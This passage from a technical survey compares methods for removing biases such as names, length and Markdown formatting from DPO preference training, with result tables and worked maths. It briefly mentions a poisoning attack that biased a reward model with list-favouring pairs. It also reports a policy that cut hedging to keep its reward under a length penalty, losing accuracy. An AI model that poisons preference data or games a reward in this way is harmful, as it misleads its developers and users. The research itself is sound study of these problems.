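The loss doesn't force the new parameter to absorb the bias, because the policy could fit the same votes by favouring headings itself. In Ferrara and colleagues' runs the parameter absorbed most of the bias, but this depended on how they set it up. If each of 60 annotators has a separate parameter, each parameter is trained only on that annotator's votes, and under gradient descent their average moves 60 times more slowly than a single shared parameter would. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use either one parameter for everyone (the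 pooled version), which doesn't require knowing who gave which label, or a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator.

### Results on planted and real biases

The next table gives the probability of a woman's name and of a black-coded name on Signed-UltraFeedback, the corpus of signed answers with simulated annotators. The percentages in brackets show how much of DPO's shift each method removed. Group-DRO and EM-DPO are methods for handling disagreement among annotators.

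| Method | 0.5B, woman | 0.5B, black | 8B, woman | 8B, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.521 |
| DPO | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.549 (89%) | 0.608 (81%) | 0.492 (95%) | 0.555 (93%) |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 0.542 (91%) | 0.595 (83%) | 0.491 (95%) | 0.552 (93%) |
| Group-DRO | 0.927 (8%) | 0.941 (11%) | 0.945 (4%) | 0.904 (18%) |
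| EM-DPO | 0.923 (9%) | 0.702 (61%) | not tested | not tested |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. Its policies' KL divergence from the reference was about two thirds that of DPO's policies. When the signatures were stripped out, the judge scored BA-DPO's answers about as highly as DPO's. However, the test favours BA-DPO because the simulated annotators follow exactly the model it assumes.

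Even a small error in the estimated bias matters at β = 0.1, because the optimal policy's log-odds shift by ten times the error. Black-coded names were preferred with a log-odds of 0.70 in pairs that differed only in the name, while BA-DPO's shared parameter settled between 0.62 and 0.68. The remaining 0.02 to 0.08 would raise the policy's log-odds for Black-coded names by 0.2 to 0.8 at the optimum. The pooled 0.5B model's log-odds rose by 0.37.

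BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added on MultiPref. When Ferrara and colleagues declared Markdown as the bias instead of length, the held-out gap fell from 0.066 to almost zero for the 0.5B model and from 0.067 to 0.033 for the 8B model.

BA-DPO corrects only the biases that the developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared just one of the two biases in the names, the other remained in the policy, along with part of the declared one. Many names differ in both gender and race, so the undeclared bias can distort the estimate of the declared one.

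### Choosing the target rate

Since votes alone can't determine how much of a shared preference is bias, someone has to choose how often the corrected policy should use the attribute. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference policy's rate. If the reference policy signs 30% of its answers with a woman's name, the corrected policy would too, even if that rate is a bias from pretraining.

The alternative is to set a target rate for women's names. Raising the rate from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 7/3, which adds 0.85 to the log-odds, so at β = 0.1 the reward for women's names must increase by 0.085 for the optimal policy to reach the target. Ferrara and colleagues search for the extra reward that gives the desired rate, and they used this method to bring a biased DPO policy to an even split.

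An even split is an obvious target for names, but someone might instead want names to reflect the people in a given profession. No frequency of headings or response length is obviously right, and the best choice depends on the question. Ferrara and colleagues call choosing a target a normative decision and say it should involve the people it affects.

### Methods built for disagreement

Group-DRO gives more weight to the group of annotators that the policy serves worst, which doesn't help when all groups have the same preferences. If every group picks the woman's name 72% of the time, any weighted average of their rates is also 72%.

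The groups disagreed about black-coded names, choosing them in about 91%, 71% and 41% of pairs that differed only in the name. Reweighting the groups would produce an even split only if the 41% group received roughly 77% of the total weight. Group-DRO removed only 11% of the shift in the small model and 18% in the large one. On MultiPref, where each annotator counted as a group, Group-DRO didn't shorten DPO's answers.

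EM-DPO trains one policy for each type of annotator it detects and then combines the policies. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into a single type. It reduced bias on black-coded names by 61%, mostly by mixing policies with opposite biases, and the result varied widely between runs (±33 points). On women's names, where the annotator types agreed, it did little better than DPO.

Ferrara and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods, so the original implementations might perform somewhat differently.

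### Adjusting for the context of a label

Another approach attributes the bias to the setting in which people wrote and judged the responses. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use Reddit communities as an example. An academic forum attracts formal questions and answers, and its members vote for the more formal answers. The community thus influences the prompt, the responses and the label, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that can create misleading correlations.

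Their method, CDPO, uses a standard correction from causal inference. It estimates the preference within each context and averages the estimates, weighting each context by how common it is overall rather than how common it is for a particular prompt. In practice, it inserts the name of a context into the prompt, computes the DPO loss, repeats this for other contexts and averages the losses. The developer has to know every confounder that matters and have it recorded in the data.

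The training procedure departs from this theory. When CDPO inserts another community's name, it keeps the original community's label, so the model is never trained on how the other community would have voted. Training therefore seems to teach the model to give the same ranking whatever name appears in the prompt, rather than to average the communities' real preferences. Even averaging real preferences would not remove a bias towards long answers if every community shared it.

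Le and colleagues tested three models of up to three billion parameters on Reddit votes and on the Helpful and Harmless data. CDPO's implicit reward predicted held-out labels more accurately than DPO's in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 256 pairs, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about three points. A language model judge also compared each method's answers with the dataset's chosen responses. CDPO's win rate was higher than DPO's in five of the six comparisons, by at most 2.2 points. In the sixth, the win rates were 57.5% for CDPO, 58.2% for DPO and 59.9% for β-DPO. Neither measure shows that a bias was removed, since a model can also predict biased labels better by learning their bias.

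### Why methods for noisy labels don't remove a bias

Some variants of DPO assume that a share ε of the labels are wrong at random. The simplest use soft labels, so the loss treats the winner as better with probability 1 − ε rather than with certainty. rDPO goes further and estimates what the labels would have been without the errors.

Suppose headings add nothing to quality, but responses with headings win 60% of otherwise equal pairs, and a developer assumes that ε is 10%. The table shows how minimizing each loss would affect this bias and a real difference in quality, where the better response wins 80% of the time.

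| Loss | Preference for headings | Preference for quality | Policy's use of headings (β = 0.1, reference 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 80% | 98.3% |
| Soft labels | 58% | 74% | 96.2% |
| rDPO | 62.5% | 87.5% | 99.4% |

Soft labels weaken the bias slightly, but they also weaken the preference for quality. rDPO strengthens the bias because it corrects for random labeling errors. Such errors pull every win rate toward 50%, so undoing them moves every win rate away from 50%, whether it reflects quality or headings. These methods can help when annotators click the wrong button, but not when they share a bias, which makes their labels wrong in the same direction.

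Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, make a related criticism of rDPO, β-DPO and a method that filters the training pairs. All three treat imperfect pairs as noise or low quality without accounting for how the two responses differ.

### Training on ties

Drawing responses from many models can weaken a spurious feature in the preference pairs. A more direct correction is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, and randomly label one response in each pair as preferred. Zhang and colleagues did the opposite in their attack, biasing a reward model with pairs in which the version with a list was always labeled as preferred.

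A tie affects only the spurious feature because everything else is the same in both responses and cancels in the margin. Let m be the difference in implicit reward between the two versions. Averaged over both labels, the loss is

−½ · log σ(m) − ½ · log σ(−m)

which is lowest at m = 0, where the policy has learned no preference between them. As Moya and colleagues show in *Selective Tie Learning*, the gradient weight is (β/2) · tanh(m/2). The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1. With β = 0.1, a tie therefore has no effect when m is 0, a weight of about 0.01 when m is 0.4, and never more than 0.05.

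When annotators really favour the feature, adding ties reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If headings win 60% of the pairs that differ only in headings, adding one tie for each such pair lowers the overall win rate to 55%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then uses headings 88% of the time instead of 98%. With nine ties per pair, the win rate is 51%, and the policy still uses headings 60% of the time.

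Ties work better when the feature is only correlated with quality, because the model can then explain the labels by quality instead. But someone has to know that the tied responses are equally good. According to the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the post that presents the original research on ties, developers who can only check which answers look good after careful inspection can still use ties to reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance. Ties won't correct errors that careful inspection also misses. The proof that ties markedly reduce spurious weights also requires a stability assumption, according to the post.

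### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie does not change the policy if the policy already gives both versions the same implicit reward. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, measure how far apart the two implicit rewards are for every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. They then train a new model from the start on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

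They tested this on two tasks with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The first was a version of the hotel task from their earlier paper, with seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, that correlated with quality in training. They made ties by replacing these details in the better hotel's profile with another hotel's. In the second task, the safer of two responses was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. Here they made ties by removing all emojis from the safer response. At test time they reversed both correlations, so a model that relied on them would do badly.

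| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the whole pool, where the two methods use the same ties.

Some ties can do harm, because a tie that changes several features at once may reduce the policy's reliance on one while increasing its reliance on another. Moya and colleagues also tried a method that needs more computation and predicts each tie's overall effect from the shape of the loss. In a simulation, it correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. Yet choosing ties by m alone worked about as well on the hotel task and better on the emoji task.

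In both tasks, the labels depended only on quality or safety, and the researchers created the correlation with the spurious features. The tests therefore don't show how well ties counteract annotators' own liking for emojis. Ties are also harder to construct from real preference data, especially for length, since shortening an answer changes its content. Moya and colleagues don't settle how to make reliable ties or how many to use.

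### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Yamamoto and Kawahara look for ties already in the data. They use DPO to help a model recall facts it learned from a set of documents. The chosen response is a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own answer to the same question. In their data, about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct, so most pairs taught it to avoid correct answers that differed from the reference in wording or length.

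In SD-DPO, another language model judges whether the rejected answer is factually correct. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, SD-DPO swaps the chosen and rejected labels and multiplies the loss by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. For example, if two of every five rejected answers are wrong, the weight is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The two normal pairs then push toward the reference answers' style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push away from it with a total strength of 3 × 2/3, which is also 2.

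Randomizing the labels on the style-only pairs, or deleting those pairs, would leave the push from the other pairs in place. Reversing the labels cancels that push exactly, but only at the start of training and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. As the model learns the facts, the normal pairs lose weight faster than the reversed ones, which can shift the model toward the style of its own earlier answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit the amount of training to stay close to the starting point.

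SD-DPO improved accuracy on questions about long stories, while ordinary DPO with the same reference answers did not. SD-DPO also reached 98.2% overall accuracy on a test of facts that change over time. These results concern factual recall, where a judge can compare an answer with a reference or a source document. Answers to open-ended requests for advice can't be checked this way, so a judge biased toward lists could mistake a difference in style for one in substance.

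### When the bias moves to another attribute

Correcting a policy's bias toward one attribute can make it rely more on another. R-DPO's length penalty at its published strength (α = 0.02) cut the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens, but their Markdown rate rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% for the reference policy. One explanation is that the model could no longer gain reward through length, so it used formatting instead.

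The evidence for this explanation is limited, because a model whose answers shrink that much may change in many ways. At the milder α = 0.005, the rate was 63%, which is within the uncertainty of DPO's rate. In the 8B model, it was the same as DPO's. SamPO, which also targets length, left most of the formatting bias, with a held-out gap of 0.053 compared with 0.066 for DPO.

Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift reward bias substitution and found a clearer case with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against a reward model while penalising long answers. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Hedging lengthens answers and reward models tend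 to penalise it, so a model can easily shorten an answer and keep its reward by hedging less.

### What a fixed set of responses can't show

Lamparth and colleagues use a simple example to prove that such a shift can't be detected from scores on a fixed set of responses. In the example, a reward counts length, confidence and real quality equally, and a correction removes length from it. The reward, the correction and the test responses stay the same while the reference policy changes, which changes the kind of answer that tends to be long.

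| In the reference policy, longer answers are | Change in confidence after the correction | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and no more or less confident | None | Better | Success |
| Worse and more confident | Lower | Better | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly better and more confident | Lower | Slightly worse | Substitution |
| Better, and no more or less confident | None | Worse | Overcorrection |

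Every score on the fixed responses is identical in the four cases, even if the evaluator knows the real quality of each response. The cases differ only in what the policies write. The definition of substitution is broad and covers any change in another spurious attribute without an improvement in quality. In the third row, for example, the correction lowers confidence, which is not what people usually mean by a bias moving elsewhere.

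Lamparth and colleagues extend the argument to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the reward, which works because a DPO policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward. The four-way example applies directly to corrections that edit a trained model's implicit reward. R-DPO and SamPO instead change the loss and require retraining, so the new implicit reward may not equal the old one minus a length term. The limitation of fixed test responses still applies to both methods.

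Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring real quality and the other spurious attributes in the policies' own answers, before and after the correction, is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning, and none reports all of these measurements. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but didn't track the other attributes. Even a study that reported them all could miss a bias that moved to an attribute it didn't measure.
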